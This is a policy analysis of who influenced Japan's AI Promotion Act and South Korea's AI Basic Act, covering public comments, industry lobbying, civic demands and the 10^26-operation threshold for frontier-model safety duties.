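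The panels thought Japanese companies took compliance so seriously that they would overreact to a new rule and might drop research and services it allowed. Binding rules also take time to write, because a law that restricts people's rights must define exactly what it covers. Ministries can revise a guideline much faster when the technology changes. The panels admitted that guidelines depend on companies' willingness to follow them. They concluded that the state should regulate by law only where it could not expect companies to deal with a risk voluntarily, and should use each field's existing statutes before writing new ones.

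To show that existing law had some force, the report described three recent crimes involving AI that the criminal code covered. One offender used generative AI to write a computer virus, another put celebrities' faces into sexual videos, and a third used AI to invent a woman and swindled people out of money.

The panels cited a survey in which only 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed, and 77 per cent wanted regulation. The panels argued that people would use AI more if they trusted it, so the government should publish a guideline based on the G7's Hiroshima Process, a set of principles for advanced AI that Japan led work on in 2023. They also wanted the government to investigate serious incidents and tell the public what it learned. They favoured a statute for these tasks because the government would need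 information from companies in Japan and abroad.

Many people who commented on the draft drew the opposite conclusion from the low usage figures. One person wrote that Japanese people used AI less because they knew enough to see that it was unreliable and unsafe. Others argued that companies could ignore a guideline and that deepfakes were already hurting people whom existing law had failed to protect. Even the electronics association, JEITA, questioned the argument about law-abiding firms, since foreign companies supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan. SoftBank, the telecoms group, warned that some foreign firms might weigh the penalties against the profits and move into grey areas.

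The panels' reasoning works least well for catastrophic risk. Their report has a chart matching 14 AI risks with the laws that apply to them. In the final version, the column for laws has an entry for every risk except the fear that people could lose control of AGI and that society would be thrown into disorder, which is marked "none". The report also mentions that AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and carry out cyberattacks. It leaves the response to the ministries responsible for national security.

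For physical safety and for failures that spread from one system to another, the panels recommended considering new rules once a new risk had emerged and existing frameworks could not handle it. Waiting is reasonable for fraud, but the rules would come too late to prevent an irreversible accident. Elsewhere, they said the government should consider whether to regulate AI that is very likely to cause grave harm, which leaves some room to act in advance, but they did not propose such a rule.

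### The stricter ideas they passed over

Stricter rules had been proposed in Japan and adopted abroad. The LDP project team's February 2024 outline included reporting duties for developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, such as those trained with more than 10^25 operations, and to report incidents. A United States order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The panels described the two foreign systems in their introduction. They kept the idea that a government should gather information from developers, but made this depend on the developers' cooperation.

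The panels also doubted that the size of a model was a good trigger for regulation. They noted that some new systems performed very well without being especially large, and said the government needed to study what else to consider. Companies disagreed. Google and the AI Governance Association, an industry body, agreed with the panels. JEITA wanted Japan to keep in step with foreign rules, including on training compute. Salesforce, an American software company, said compute was an important measure but should not be used alone. The final report left unchanged the sentence that JEITA had quoted from the draft.

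Events in Washington do not fully explain Japan's choice. President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, nearly four weeks after the panels discussed their draft. Japanese officials could have expected this once he won the November election, but the panels cited only adoption, competitiveness and flexibility as their reasons, which fit what ministers had been saying about AI for some time.

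### What the public asked for, and what it got

The Cabinet Office took comments on the draft from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025, about four weeks that included the New Year holiday. It counted 4,217 comments from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. The organisations included Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank, along with associations of newspapers, record companies, animators and consumer advisers. Neither ALIGN nor any other group that works mainly on catastrophic risk was among the 38. Safety researchers may have commented as individuals, whose names the Cabinet Office did not publish.

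Individuals wrote mostly about copyright, deepfakes, false information and regulation. They asked for penalties, for disclosure of the data companies use to train models, and for watermarks on generated images. Some objected to the list of people consulted and wanted artists and other rights holders on the panels and at the hearings. The organisations worried more about the cost of complying. They asked the government not to demand too much information, to define its terms, and to keep any certification scheme in line with international standards.

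Only 55 of the 4,557 comments, or about 1 per cent, concerned the part of the draft closest to catastrophic risk, a short section on physical safety, systemic risk and national security. Some people may have raised the subject under other headings, as JEITA did. In a published comment on this section, Meta asked for a scientific definition of systemic risk so that unfounded worries would not hold back AI development.

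In its comment, JEITA agreed that officials should first look for gaps in existing law. It wrote that if they did consider a new legal framework, they should concentrate on the risks for which the draft chart listed no law. The chart had two such risks at that stage: harmful interactions between people and AI, such as a chatbot user's suicide, and loss of control of AGI. The Cabinet Office replied, as it did to hundreds of points, that it had noted the opinion and expected it to serve as a reference for future policy.

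This demand failed the test for influence. JEITA made it through an official channel before the panels settled the report, and named the risk it meant, but the final report proposed no rule on losing control of AGI and the Act contains none. The Cabinet Office did accept another JEITA proposal, adding a phrase about AI's promise for scientific discovery and human creativity to the introduction almost exactly as written. JEITA was not an outside safety expert, since its members make and sell technology, and it may have pointed to a distant risk partly to keep new rules away from nearer ones. But it had identified a real gap, and nobody from a safety organisation appears among the named contributors to press the point.

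The Cabinet Office did make one related change to the chart, adding the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention beside harmful interactions between people and AI after an individual suggested it. The suggestion, the reply and the new entry are all on record, so the change can be traced to one anonymous citizen. The change gave no one new protection, because the law already existed, and it left AGI as the only risk in the chart with no law listed beside it.

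In reply to individuals who wanted penalties and binding rules, the Cabinet Office made a more substantial addition, giving examples of what a government guideline might cover. These included developers taking steps to reduce inappropriate outputs, disclosing the main features and risks of their systems, and making their training data suitably transparent. Record companies and newspapers had also asked for more openness about training data. The official reply links the new passage to the public's comments, which is better evidence than most claims of influence have. But the Cabinet Office took the examples from the Hiroshima Process principles, which Japan had already accepted in 2023. The public seems to have persuaded officials to mention these measures but not to make any of them compulsory.

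Business groups were on the winning side of that argument. In its submission, the Japan Association of New Economy called for a system that would promote innovation, and added that companies needed safer AI to overcome their doubts about using it. It opposed penalties because they could discourage research. The panels had leaned this way before the association wrote, so the outcome is not evidence that it changed their minds.

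A request from NICT, the state research institute, illustrates the same problem. NICT asked for rules that would not obstruct researchers who build badly behaved models or attack existing ones to study their safety. The final report says the government should consider how regulation would apply to such research. But the panels had already written that passage before they received the request, since another comment, from a company called Chiteki Rieki, quotes nearly the same words from the draft.

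Most of the other changes were small. The Cabinet Office added labour law to the chart, updated the account of American policy, and stressed the importance of teaching people to use AI. It responded to requests for compulsory labels on generated content by adding a sentence noting that some other countries require them and that Japan should watch these examples. The replies do not record every change. For example, JEITA had suggested replacing "implementation" of AI with "use" in the draft's slogan about making Japan the easiest country for AI. The Cabinet Office replied only that it had noted the idea, but the final slogan refers to developing and using AI.

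On 4 February 2025 the panels met for half an hour to approve the revised report. The minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), record that the secretariat told members the revisions did not change the substance, and summarise members' remarks without naming the speakers. One member argued that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation. Another called for independent audits of sensitive decisions by the new AI headquarters, and a third called for stronger protection of consumers against discrimination and fraud. None of the recorded remarks mentions loss of control or mass-casualty weapons.

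Masaaki Taira, who later spoke about both dangers at an international conference, attended as digital minister. He told the meeting that Japan would minimise risks and maximise benefits in order to become the world's most AI-friendly country, and that this position would not change. The members then approved the report without objection.

### From the report to the bill

Officials began writing the bill well before the public comment period ended. According to copies of internal papers a Japanese lawyer has posted online, the Cabinet Office prepared an outline in December 2024 for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks the wording of government bills. The outline already included the AI Strategic Headquarters, the basic plan and the goal of making Japan's AI industries more competitive. A longer Cabinet Office explanation from January 2025 put companies' duties in Article 7 and citizens'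 in Article 8, where they remain in the Act.

On 20 January, three days before the comment period closed, the Cabinet Office was answering questions about single words in the bill from government lawyers reviewing it for clear drafting. The lawyers had noticed, for example, that two articles spoke of the public's interest in promoting AI research, and asked whether the drafters meant interest in AI itself. The Cabinet Office revised the wording in response, which makes this a well-documented case of someone changing the bill.

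Despite the overlap, the consultation may have been more than a formality, because the Cabinet Office could still have altered the bill in February and the public was commenting on the panels' report rather than the bill. But by late January, anyone who wanted a different kind of law, such as one with duties for the developers of the most capable models, would have had to persuade officials to reconsider a structure they were already refining. A safety expert would have had a better chance of persuading them in the autumn of 2024, before the draft report existed.

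Public pressure might explain one difference between the December outline and the Act. The outline called for transparency and proper conduct in AI research and use but named no harms. Article 3 of the Act lists specific harms, which are close to what individuals had complained about and do not include catastrophic risk. But outlines leave out detail, and the draft report had already discussed the listed harms, so the drafters may have intended to include them all along.

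Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for science and technology policy, told the 4 February meeting that the government aimed to submit the bill during the current session of the Diet, Japan's parliament. The Diet passed it less than four months later, on 28 May 2025. Outsiders can also speak to lawmakers at committee hearings. The Cabinet Office's papers end before that stage, so they don't show whether a witness warned about catastrophic risk or whether any testimony shaped the resolutions attached to the bill. The Diet uses such resolutions to tell the government how it would like a law applied. They are not legally binding, so even a strongly worded one on loss of control would not have changed companies' duties under the Act.

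## Who was heard when South Korea wrote its AI Basic Act?

South Korea spent more than four years on its AI law, and civic groups criticised the drafts for much of that time. Digital-rights groups sent lawmakers detailed opinions, and a civic witness spoke at a committee hearing. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body that can recommend changes but not order them, supported several of their demands. The groups probably got the clause they most disliked removed, but they lost on most other points. No witness or written opinion on record came from an organisation that works mainly on the safety of advanced AI.

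### The first bills

*South Korea’s Evolving AI Regulations* (Lee, 2025) traces the idea of a general AI law to July 2020. Until then, Korean policy had concentrated on catching up with the United States and Europe. The government's December 2019 AI strategy followed the principle "allow first, regulate later", as Jinbonet's president, Byoung-il Oh, wrote for APC before the 2024 election. Companies were to regulate themselves with the help of an ethics code.

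In 2020, South Korea's Human Rights Commission asked the National Assembly to add human rights protections to a bill promoting the AI industry, according to Park Cheol-eung in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*. The commission warned of discrimination, surveillance and pornographic deepfakes.

A scandal over Lee Luda, a chatbot released in December 2020, soon made these worries concrete. The chatbot made hateful remarks about women, disabled people and other groups, and its developer had trained it on people's private messages without their consent. On 24 May 2021, 120 civic groups called for an AI law with national supervision, transparency, risk assessment and remedies for people harmed by AI.

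In early 2023, the Assembly's science and communications committee discussed a text that combined several lawmakers' bills. Oh wrote that MSIT took part in consultations on the text, and that the text contained the "allow first, regulate later" principle and gave AI providers no duties to control risks.

Software companies also had access to the process. BSA, which represents software firms worldwide, sent its opinion to both the committee and the ministry on 13 February 2023 (BSA, 2023). It understood that a bill by the lawmaker Yoon Doo-hyun would be the basis for the combined text, which was then in final review. So BSA knew which bill to comment on before the civic groups attacked the "allow first" clause in March.

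The groups then drafted their own bill. They discussed it with other activists and experts at an APC-funded forum on 22 November 2023 and planned to ask the next Assembly to introduce it. The combined bill expired with the old Assembly in May 2024, so both sides had to start again.

### The case for speed and restraint

Companies wanted a law partly because they lacked common standards. Several ministries were pursuing their own AI policies, which made it harder for them to plan, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024). A single law could define AI and set out what the government expected. Supporters of the law also feared that further delay would make South Korea less competitive.

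The ministry wanted few restrictions in that law. It argued that AI adoption was at an early stage, so the state should help the industry grow and add rules gradually. Oh reported that companies and sympathetic experts made the case more bluntly, saying that Europe was regulating AI because it had fallen behind, while South Korea had firms such as Naver and Kakao building their own large models.

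Civic groups replied that the state did not need a new law to support AI. An older law on digital technology already allowed such support, and the ministry had budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025. They also argued that waiting would make some rules harder to adopt, because companies that had already built a harmful product would resist a ban. These are strong arguments against the case for restraint, but they do not address companies' complaint about inconsistent policies.

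### What the Seoul summit added

South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, about a week before the new Assembly began its term. The day before the summit, civic groups published a joint statement through the digital committee of Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers. They welcomed growing international concern about AI's dangers and asked governments for strong rules to protect people's safety and rights.

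*South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) argues that the summit gave South Korea an "AI safety bug" and that its politicians felt they had to act quickly to be at the forefront, but it cites no lawmaker or official who said so. Lawmakers had been working on an AI law since 2020, so the summit cannot explain why South Korea wanted one, but it may have made the new Assembly more eager to finish it.

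The summit's most likely effect on the text is Article 12, which provides for an AI safety institute. The government had used the summit to make its plan for the institute official, and two early bills in the new Assembly included it. The article gave the institute a legal basis, but the institute was due to open in November 2024 whether or not the law had passed. The summit's role in creating the institute is clearer than any role it may have had in the rest of the Act.

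### The hearing in September 2024

The committee held a public hearing in September 2024, when ten AI bills were before the Assembly. The Korea Times names three experts who spoke:

- **Bae Kyung-hoon**, director of LG AI Research, a company laboratory, proposed a minimal set of standards that lawmakers could amend later.
- **Choi Kyung-jin**, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted only basic principles in the AI law, with separate rules suited to each field.
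- **Yoo Seung-ik**, deputy director at People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a civic watchdog, called for effective and appropriate enforcement.

None of the three represented AI safety research in the narrow sense of work on how advanced systems fail or escape control. Bae could have described such problems from a developer's point of view, but the law would regulate his employer. The Korea Times does not list every witness, and a search did not turn up a full list, so a safety researcher may have spoken without being mentioned in its report.

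Many participants agreed with Bae and Choi that the law should contain only essential provisions, and the final Act is close to that advice. But the ministry already wanted a light law, so their testimony may only have supported a choice it had made.

### The merger and the vote

At the hearing, the governing People Power Party stressed support for industry and the opposition Democratic Party stressed safety rules. Shin & Kim list 19 bills that went into the final text: five from the governing party, 12 from the opposition and two with sponsors from both. (The Future of Privacy Forum counts 20.) The bills did not divide as clearly along party lines. One opposition bill would have exempted AI trials from some regulations, and another contained the phrase "allow first, regulate later".

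The committee's chair, Choi Min-hee of the Democratic Party, had urged lawmakers to combine the bills, and a subcommittee did so in November 2024. Oh complained in APC that the subcommittee met only twice to review a law with so many disputed points. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* reported that both parties now wanted to pass the bill and that the science and technology sectors had been asking for it.

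The combined bill then went to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law two weeks earlier, and the Assembly had impeached him on 14 December. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports three objections:

- Kim Yong-min, a Democratic Party lawmaker, attacked the exemption for defence and national security. He said that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the recent "insurrection" and asked whether the exemption could permit this. He also wanted the high-impact category to include defence AI.
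- Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to the ministry's new power to investigate companies, which he said was not in the original bills.
- Jeong Hyang-mi, head of copyright at the culture ministry, wanted developers of generative AI to disclose a list of their training data.

Yoo Sang-im, the science minister, replied to Kim that the AI Basic Act should pass as a general law and that parliament could write a separate law for defence if necessary. He dismissed Jeong's request, saying Prime Minister Han Duck-soo had settled the matter that morning. Kim Hyun, a Democratic Party lawmaker, also rejected the request. The committee approved the bill the same day.

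The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. Oh wrote that no lawmaker had fought to protect citizens from AI's risks. He was right that the parties barely disagreed by then, but the judiciary committee debate was an exception, because Kim Yong-min raised one of the civic groups' main concerns there and lost.

### What the civic groups demanded

The fullest list of demands is in a joint opinion of 31 October 2024 from Jinbonet, the Institute for Digital Rights, PSPD and Minbyun's digital committee. The groups had already published an opinion in July on a leading bill by Jeong Jeom-sig of the governing party. In October they compared 11 bills clause by clause and said what they would change. The table compares their main demands with the Act. "Weakened" means the Act contains only part of what they wanted, whether or not that part is there because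 of them.

| Demand | What the Act contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop "allow first, regulate later" | No such clause | Adopted |
| Create an AI safety institute | Article 12 provides for one | Adopted |
| Use a definition of AI compatible with the OECD's | A similar definition of an "AI system", beside an older definition of AI | Weakened |
| Distinguish developers from firms that use their AI | Two categories of firm, with largely the same duties | Weakened |
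| List more high-risk uses | Adds the assessment of school pupils, but not emotion recognition, immigration or elections | Weakened |
| Require human rights impact assessments for high-risk AI | Firms must only "endeavor" to assess the impact | Weakened |
| Punish firms that neglect their duties | Small fines, in limited cases | Weakened |
| Regulate general-purpose AI and disclose training data | Safety duties for the largest models, but no disclosure duty | Weakened |
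| Let affected people object, refuse and complain | No such rights | Refused |
| Ban the most dangerous uses | No bans | Refused |
| Add duties on data quality, activity logs and accident reports for high-risk AI | None of these in the list of high-impact duties | Refused |
| Require an emergency stop for high-risk AI | No such duty | Refused |
| Create an independent regulator | MSIT enforces the Act | Refused |
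| Treat military and intelligence AI as high-risk | The Act exempts AI used only for defence or national security | Refused |

The groups wanted bans on practices such as social scoring, which rates citizens by their behaviour, and building facial recognition databases from photographs on the internet. Only one of the 11 bills banned any uses, and it left the list of banned uses to a later government decree. The groups criticised this bill too, because officials would decide what to prohibit while parliament wrote broad exceptions into the law.

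The groups' complaint about remedies started with the word "user", which can leave out the person an AI decision affects, like the job applicant in Park's example. A suspect may never know that the police profiled her with AI. The groups therefore wanted rights for everyone affected, whether or not they use the system. One opposition bill gave users the right to an explanation, to object and to refuse, but it was unclear whether it covered people like the suspect.

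The Act defines affected people, which Oh welcomed. Under Article 3, they should also be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. This is a general principle, with no procedure for getting the explanation or challenging the decision. So Oh was right that the Act gives affected people no remedy, though his summary left out this principle.

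The groups had little success changing the duties for high-risk AI. Jeong Jeom-sig's bill already contained the five duties that Article 34 of the Act now imposes. The groups called these duties vague and asked for specific ones, such as keeping logs that investigators could use after an accident. The Act does not include the specific duties they requested.

The enforcement provisions changed more. None of the 11 bills punished companies for neglecting their duties for high-risk AI, and the groups complained that the ministry kept saying penalties needed social consensus. The final text gave the ministry powers of investigation and correction and added the small fines. This matches Yoo's call for effective enforcement at the September hearing, which reached lawmakers through an official channel, but the surviving accounts do not record who proposed the change. The ministry may have wanted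 it, since it gained authority, and one of the eight other bills in the merger may already have contained it.

The assessment of school pupils is a similar case. None of the 11 bills had an education entry, according to the groups' comparison, and the groups asked for one covering evaluation, access to opportunities and monitoring for cheating. Two months later, the Act covered the assessment of pupils. The groups had taken the idea from foreign rules, including the European Union's AI Act, and the drafters could have taken it from the same rules.

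The groups also demanded, without success, that high-risk systems be required to have an emergency stop, as a bill by the opposition lawmaker Cho In-cheol required for AI products. This demand is relevant to catastrophic risk because a reliable way to shut down a system is also important to researchers who worry about losing control of AI. But the groups' own examples were closer to daily life. They cited an industrial robot that mistook a worker for a box and crushed him, and a bank that dismissed 240 call-centre workers after introducing an AI service.

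South Korea's older law on digital technology lets the science minister set rules for an emergency shutdown, but Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* that the ministry did not appear to have issued any. Their report, published by Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, concluded that the AI Basic Act focused on industrial development. A less involved observer, 양승엽 (2025), broadly agreed in a journal of a state institute for health and social affairs, finding that the Act combined European rights protection with American industrial promotion and leaned towards the latter.

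Some activists say they had no part in the process at all. A member of AI Civil Action, a civic coalition, told the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* in 2026 that the ministry-led process had excluded civil society and that nobody had consulted the Human Rights Commission. That may be true of the ministry's own drafting, but the Assembly heard Yoo and had received the commission's advice on earlier bills. The groups had access to lawmakers, but few of their requests made it into the text in full.

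### Did the groups defeat "allow first, regulate later"?

The dispute over "allow first, regulate later" is the best test of the groups' influence because they made a simple request, to delete one clause. Both they and the commission asked for this in 2023, and the final Act does not contain the clause.

The date of the change is less certain. In their October 2024 opinion, the four groups wrote that the previous Assembly, whose term ended in May 2024, had already deleted the clause because civil society objected. Law professor Sangchul Park places the deletion in the review that followed the April 2024 election. A search found no committee record showing when or why lawmakers deleted the clause.

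Both accounts may be partly right. Lawmakers could have agreed to drop the clause from the old bill, but that bill expired, so the new Assembly had to decide again. The clause returned after the election, in Article 11 of a bill by Kim Sung-won of the governing party and Article 14 of one by Kim Woo-young of the opposition. The groups opposed both in October. In November, the subcommittee merged these two bills with the others and left the clause out.

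By then it was easy to omit, because the groups had found it in only two of the 11 bills they examined. Most sponsors had already decided by October not to include it, so if the groups changed lawmakers' minds, they probably did so before that month.

The commission's support probably helped, since lawmakers find it harder to ignore a state body than a campaign group. But its recommendation was not entirely separate from the campaign. Civic groups had urged the commission to take an active role on AI, and Jinbonet's activists had worked on the research behind the commission's 2022 AI guidelines and impact assessment tool. The recommendation therefore gave the campaign a second, more official way to reach lawmakers.

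Other events could also have weakened support for the clause. European lawmakers agreed on their AI Act at the end of 2023, which made a promise to regulate later look out of step with Europe. Hosting the Seoul summit may have made it awkward for South Korea to keep such a promise in its bill. In August 2024, a wave of sexual deepfakes, many showing teenage girls, led the president to declare an emergency. That was too late to explain a deletion before May, but it could have discouraged lawmakers from restoring the clause in November.

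The ministry is a less likely source of the change because, according to Park, it had been trying to keep the clause. The groups and the commission probably influenced the text, but without a committee record nobody can say how much they contributed compared with events abroad.

Deleting the clause gave companies no new duties, and the pressure to delay regulation continued. At an Assembly hearing in February 2025, industry representatives asked for a grace period of two or three years, according to Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. Lawmakers later considered a bill to suspend some of the Act's duties. MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* reported on 1 September 2025 that the Human Rights Commission had asked the Assembly's speaker to treat the bill with caution. The ministry eventually gave companies a grace period, which temporarily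 provided much of what they would have gained from "allow first".

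## How did South Korea come to set safety duties for the largest models, and whom do they bind?

The Ministry of Science and ICT cited American rules when it set the threshold for the safety duties in Article 32 of the AI Basic Act at 10^26 floating-point operations. Trade bodies asked the ministry to stop using computation as a test, but it kept the threshold. Two days before the Act took effect, officials said they believed no model in the world met the conditions for these duties.

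### What Article 32 requires

The statute leaves the amount of training computation to the enforcement decree and the practical details to a ministry notice, a binding rule that ranks below the decree. In August 2026 the ministry was still consulting on the notice. BSA, the software industry body, commented on the draft and summarised the rules. By its account, a system must meet three conditions before the duties apply:

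- its training used at least 10^26 operations
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it risks having a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety and basic rights

The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks, handle safety accidents and report to the minister. The draft notice defines a risk as the chance that AI will harm someone's life, physical safety or basic rights, combined with how severe the harm could be.

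The developer therefore checks its own model. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, says the duty amounts to writing a risk management plan, documenting it and submitting the results. ITIF wanted parliament to authorise the country's AI safety institute to test systems already in use, which suggests that the Act had not clearly given the institute that authority. However, if the ministry suspects a breach of Article 32, it can demand documents, visit a company's offices and order corrections, as BSA explained in an earlier submission.

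The duties can also apply to companies outside South Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The draft decree required an AI company with no office in the country to appoint a local representative if it met any of four conditions: annual sales of 1 trillion won, AI service sales of 10 billion won, a million Korean users a day, or a government request for data after an incident.

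A company that adapts someone else's model could also come under Article 32, because the draft notice gives the full set of duties to any company that substantially changes an AI so that it meets the conditions. Lee (2026) points out in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a system can count as both high-performance and high-impact. A hospital tool built on a very large model might therefore have to meet one set of rules because of its size and another because of its use.

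### Where the clause and the number came from

The origin of the safety clause is unclear. Shin & Kim name the sponsors of the 19 bills that went into the Act, but not which bill, if any, contained the clause. The closest known demand came in October 2024, when the digital-rights groups asked for rules on general-purpose AI, a request that Article 32 meets only in part.

The idea of using training computation to decide which models the duties cover probably came from abroad, since the EU's AI Act and the US executive order of October 2023 both used it. Korean lawmakers left the threshold out of the Act, and the ministry set it by looking at what other governments had chosen.

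The Ministry of Science and ICT explained its choice in a press release on 12 November, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It cited technical progress and foreign rules "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". In a note, it compared the EU's figure of 10^25 with the 10^26 in California's new law on frontier AI (the most advanced models).

When the ministry first proposed 10^26, it was following either a revoked federal order or a state bill that had not yet become law. President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025, and the Korean draft decree already contained the figure on 8 September 2025, three weeks before California's governor signed the state law. The ministry also had a reason to prefer the higher number, because the same release says that it concentrated on promoting AI and kept regulation to the minimum necessary.

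The release says companies, civic groups, experts and other ministries contributed to the draft, but it doesn't name any of the experts. It therefore doesn't show whether anyone who works on AI safety helped choose the threshold or argued for a lower one.

South Korea may have been the first single country to set safety duties for the largest models in national law. Officials described the duties as a world first, according to The Korea Herald, but the EU began applying its rules for general-purpose models, which include extra duties for the largest ones, in August 2025, five months before the Korean law took effect.

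### What 10^26 operations means

An advanced AI chip might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A company with 30,000 of these chips would perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 8.3 million seconds, or roughly 96 days. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days, and with 3,000 it would take more than two and a half years.

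The EU's threshold, 10^25, is a tenth as high, so the company with 30,000 chips would cross it in less than ten days. The EU presumes that a model above that threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to show otherwise. In South Korea, a model above 10^26 must also meet the other two conditions before its developer has any duties under Article 32.

The Korean law counts all the operations a company uses in training, however long they take, but many accounts wrongly describe the threshold as a speed. The English version of the ministry's release gives it as operations "per second", as do Lee, BSA's December 2025 submission and Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (2025). The mistake is easy to make because "FLOPs" can mean a number of operations, while "FLOPS" usually means operations per second. If the threshold were a speed, a company would need to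 run about 250 billion of the chips in this example at once to reach it.

It is less clear which operations count. The draft notice counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). A company may leave out computation that did not materially improve the system's performance. That presumably covers failed training runs, but BSA complained that the draft does not define a material contribution.

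BSA also objected that a company that fine-tunes another's model could become responsible for training it did not carry out. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and a customer adds 5 × 10^24. The total reaches 10^26, so if the other conditions are met, the customer takes on duties covering the model's whole life. The original developer has no duties under Article 32 because its own model fell short of 10^26. BSA argued that the customer should answer only for risks that its changes created.

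This is a flaw in the draft, but it would rarely affect a small company unless the original model was already almost at the threshold. Adding 5 × 10^24 operations would take 1,000 of the same chips about 145 days, far more computing than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

### How the decree changed between drafts

Lee writes that the ministry had planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but missed the deadline. It presented one to the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September. On 17 September it added two draft notices and five draft guidelines, and asked the public for opinions on the whole package. The formal comment period on a revised decree ran from 12 November to 22 December.

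The president signed the final decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology closes consultation*, and it took effect the next day. The ministry therefore had about four weeks to read the last comments and finish the text. It was also accepting opinions on the notices and guidelines until the day of the signing.

Industry groups commented in both rounds. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, commented on the September draft and proposed replacement wording for Article 23 of the decree, which sets the threshold. BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to the ministry in March, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. ITIF published its recommendations while the first draft was under discussion. The table compares their main requests on the safety duties with the rules as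 BSA described them in August 2026.

| Request | Who made it | Result by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using training computation as a test | BSA, CCIA, ITIF | Refused: the threshold was still 10^26 |
| Apply the duties to models rather than systems | BSA, CCIA | Unsettled: BSA still found the rules unclear |
| Exclude fine-tuned versions of a model | CCIA | Refused in the draft notice, which counts fine-tuning |
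| Put all three conditions in the decree | CCIA | Apparently adopted |
| Let a developer prove that its model is not dangerous enough to regulate | BSA | Unclear |
| Suspend the duties as well as the fines | BSA | Refused |

The companies' second request is about who has to do the work. A model is the underlying technology and a system is a product built with it, so one language model might run a chatbot, a translation app and hundreds of other products. CCIA argued that if the duties apply to systems, companies will have to repeat much the same risk assessment for each product. Safety researchers might well agree, since a model's ability to help someone make a weapon does not depend on which app it runs in.

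CCIA's request to put all three conditions in the decree is the most likely case of influence. The September draft set the computation threshold and left the other two conditions to a notice. CCIA asked the ministry to move them into the decree to give companies more certainty. In its December submission, BSA still described the two conditions as part of the draft notice, but by August 2026 it listed all three as requirements of the decree. CCIA made this specific request before the text was final, and the text seems to have changed accordingly.

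Other explanations are possible. The November draft already allowed the ministry to add conditions based on technology and risk, so officials may have planned to write them into the decree anyway. Other groups may also have made the same request. The change makes it harder for the ministry to drop the extra conditions and regulate every model above 10^26, because a minister can rewrite a notice but needs the president's approval to change a decree.

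Not every change between the drafts favored companies. The September draft of the decree let them label AI-generated content in a form that either people or machines could read. The November draft added that a company using machine-readable labels must also tell people at least once, for example in text or speech, that AI made the content. BSA asked the ministry to restore the September wording. The ministry did not say in its release who had asked for the stricter version. The change might help people spot fakes but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

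The Act allows the decree to add fields to the list of high-impact AI, but the September draft added none, and Min criticised the ministry for this. He argued that the ministry had narrowed the law wherever it could, and that the 10^26 threshold would mean very few models ever qualified.

Lee reports that civic groups also considered the law's thresholds ineffective, and that the National Human Rights Commission warned that the unclear decree would probably leave gaps and loopholes. BSA also complained about unclear wording, but it feared that the rules would catch companies that could not have known the rules applied to them. Lee's account of the criticism mentions no comments from independent AI safety researchers.

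The threshold also stayed the same through later changes. In May 2026 the ministry proposed amending the decree, and Shin & Kim describe plans to widen the groups entitled to help with using AI and to give some AI products priority in public purchasing. BSA's August submission still gives the threshold as 10^26.

### The dispute over accident reports

The draft notice of 2026 would make the safety duties more demanding by setting deadlines for reporting safety accidents. A company would have to tell the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an accident and describe its initial response within seven days of that first report. Within 15 days it would have to explain the cause, the damage, what it had done about any remaining danger and how it would prevent another accident.

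BSA wanted companies to have more time. It pointed out that the EU generally allows 15 days to report serious incidents with high-risk AI, but only ten if someone may have died and two for the most serious disruptions to critical infrastructure. California also allows 15 days, and requires a report within 24 hours only if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. BSA asked South Korea to drop the fixed deadline for the final report and to count the reporting period only from when a company had confirmed an accident.

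Some flexibility is reasonable because engineers may not know within a day whether a fault is serious, and may not find its cause within two weeks. But the company can file a short first report that lists what it does not yet know. If the reporting period starts only when the company confirms an accident, the company can delay its report by investigating slowly.

The definition of an accident matters even more for catastrophic risk. The draft's definition covers cases where an AI malfunction or similar problem makes a risk real or seriously harms public safety. BSA wanted to limit reports to specific severe harms, such as death, serious injury or major property damage, so that companies would not have to report every wrong answer. It warned that a vague definition could lead companies to assess fewer risks so that fewer events would count as accidents.

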